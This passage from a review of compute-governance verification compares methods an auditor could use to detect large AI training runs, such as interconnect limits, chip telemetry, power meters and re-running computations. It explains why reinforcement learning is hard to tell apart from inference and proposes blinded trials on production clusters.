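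The paper contains no experiments. The method's first stage would probably flag many innocent jobs, because about 290 H100s can do 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days, so any large inference service would count as possible training. The method is therefore better for choosing whom to inspect than for proving that someone broke a rule. It also doesn't cover companies that own their chips.

### Secrecy, cost and readiness

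The table compares the methods as they stood in late 2026.

| Method | What a good result would show | What the auditor sees | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnect limit | Groups exchanged too little data for ordinary large-scale training | Amount of traffic | A few weeks of engineering for the software version; secure hardware costs more | Tested on four GPUs |
| Chip telemetry | The chips' readings didn't resemble training | Power, temperature, memory use and similar readings | Tamper-proof counters | Tested on servers with up to eight GPUs |
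| Current probe | The chip did only work resembling what the developer declared | Electric current | A guarded probe for each chip | Tested on single GPUs |
| Building power meter | No training rhythm in the power supply | Total power | A few meters per site | Simulated |
| Weight snapshots | Sampled weights came from declared runs | Hashes; inspectors need a secure way to re-run work | Secure chips, stored records, a trusted cluster | Design |
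| Network tap with re-running | Sampled traffic came from declared work | Hashes; a secure cluster handles the data | Taps, storage, a trusted cluster | Some taps built; no full system |
| Pooled cloud records | No customer's jobs added up to a large run | Customer identity, job size and traffic | Reporting rules; providers already keep most of the records | Design |

The methods that are easiest to introduce generally prove the least. Interconnect limits and power meters keep a developer's models and customers mostly private, but they can't identify a model or measure its training compute precisely. Re-running the computation can do both, but the developer has to trust a secure cluster with its most valuable data. An auditor could begin with interconnect limits and power meters while engineers develop the stronger methods. Lucid Computing presents its design as a first phase of this kind.

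Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews alongside the technical checks, because governments could set them up without new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder

Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because its chips spend most of their time generating attempts, which is a form of inference. Gholipour et al. note that developers often use the same software for this as for serving customers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster in which only a small group of servers updates the model.

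If 8,000 of a cluster's 10,000 chips were generating attempts, a classifier applied to each chip separately might label only the other 2,000 as training. The auditor would then underestimate the size of the run fivefold.

An interconnect limit has a different weakness, because a single group of chips can do substantial reinforcement learning. At the speed they reach in ordinary training, a rack of 72 GB300s could do about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in a hundred days, compared with the roughly 7 × 10²³ used in the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Generating attempts uses chips less efficiently, so the real run would take longer, but the figures are close enough for this gap to matter. Lucid Computing leaves reinforcement learning within one rack to be checked later by re-running.

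*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as methods and hardware change. None of the experiments on traffic, telemetry or electric current described above lists reinforcement learning among its workloads, so their high detection rates are weak evidence of how well an auditor could detect it.

Auditors have some possible ways to recognise reinforcement learning, and the most promising is to watch for new weights. A chip serving customers can use the same model for weeks, but a chip generating attempts for reinforcement learning needs new weights frequently. The 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B's weights would take more than nine days to cross a link limited to 1 MB/s. If the auditor had to approve every exception to that limit for loading a model, a developer running reinforcement learning across several groups of chips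 would have to request them frequently.

An auditor could also check where the output goes. Answers to customers leave the data centre, while attempts made during reinforcement learning go to scoring programs and then to the chips that update the model. If 8,000 GPUs each generated 10,000 tokens per second for customers, they would send out about 160 megabytes of text per second. If a network tap recorded far less, the auditor could ask what the chips were doing. They might be idle or running AI agents for the company's own researchers, so this test alone wouldn't identify reinforcement learning.

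The timing of the work may also help. Gholipour et al. point out that a developer generates attempts in planned batches and often repeats the same tasks, whereas customers' requests arrive unpredictably. Chips may also sit idle at the end of a batch while the longest attempts finish. These differences could appear in power readings, though asynchronous training would reduce this idle time.

The most reliable approach is probably to require the developer to declare reinforcement learning and then check the declaration. The company-wide records that Dean and Larsen propose would already mark any inference that feeds into training. An auditor could re-run a sample of the attempts with the declared weights, then re-run the update that used those attempts. The auditor would not have to guess from traffic or power, but would need the trusted cluster, which nobody has yet built for this purpose.

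### Trials on production clusters

Much of this uncertainty comes from testing on small or simulated systems. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many GPUs but don't yet have the equipment, and Lucid Computing intends to test its design on a partner's cluster. For a convincing trial, a large developer would need to provide several racks of a working cluster for at least a few weeks. The racks would handle real customer traffic, pretraining, experiments and both synchronous and asynchronous reinforcement learning.

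An outside organisation should run the trial, because the developer could control the readings or choose workloads that are easy to classify. The organisation would install the sensors and keep the schedule secret from the analysts, who would have to identify what each group of chips was doing and estimate how much compute it used. A separate team would try to hide training from the analysts. The organisers could publish the error rates for each type of work without revealing the developer's models or its customers' data.

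The organisers should also report false alarms and any slowdown for customers, since a company is unlikely to accept a system that keeps interrupting its service. If the monitors raised no false alarms in three weeks, and alarms occur independently, the organisers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one a week.

The most useful test would compare reinforcement learning with a busy customer-facing AI service on the same type of chip. If analysts could reliably tell them apart, an auditor could use inexpensive sensors to monitor both main stages of training. Otherwise, the auditor would have to re-run computations or examine detailed company records to check reinforcement learning, even in a cluster where the sensors caught every pretraining run.
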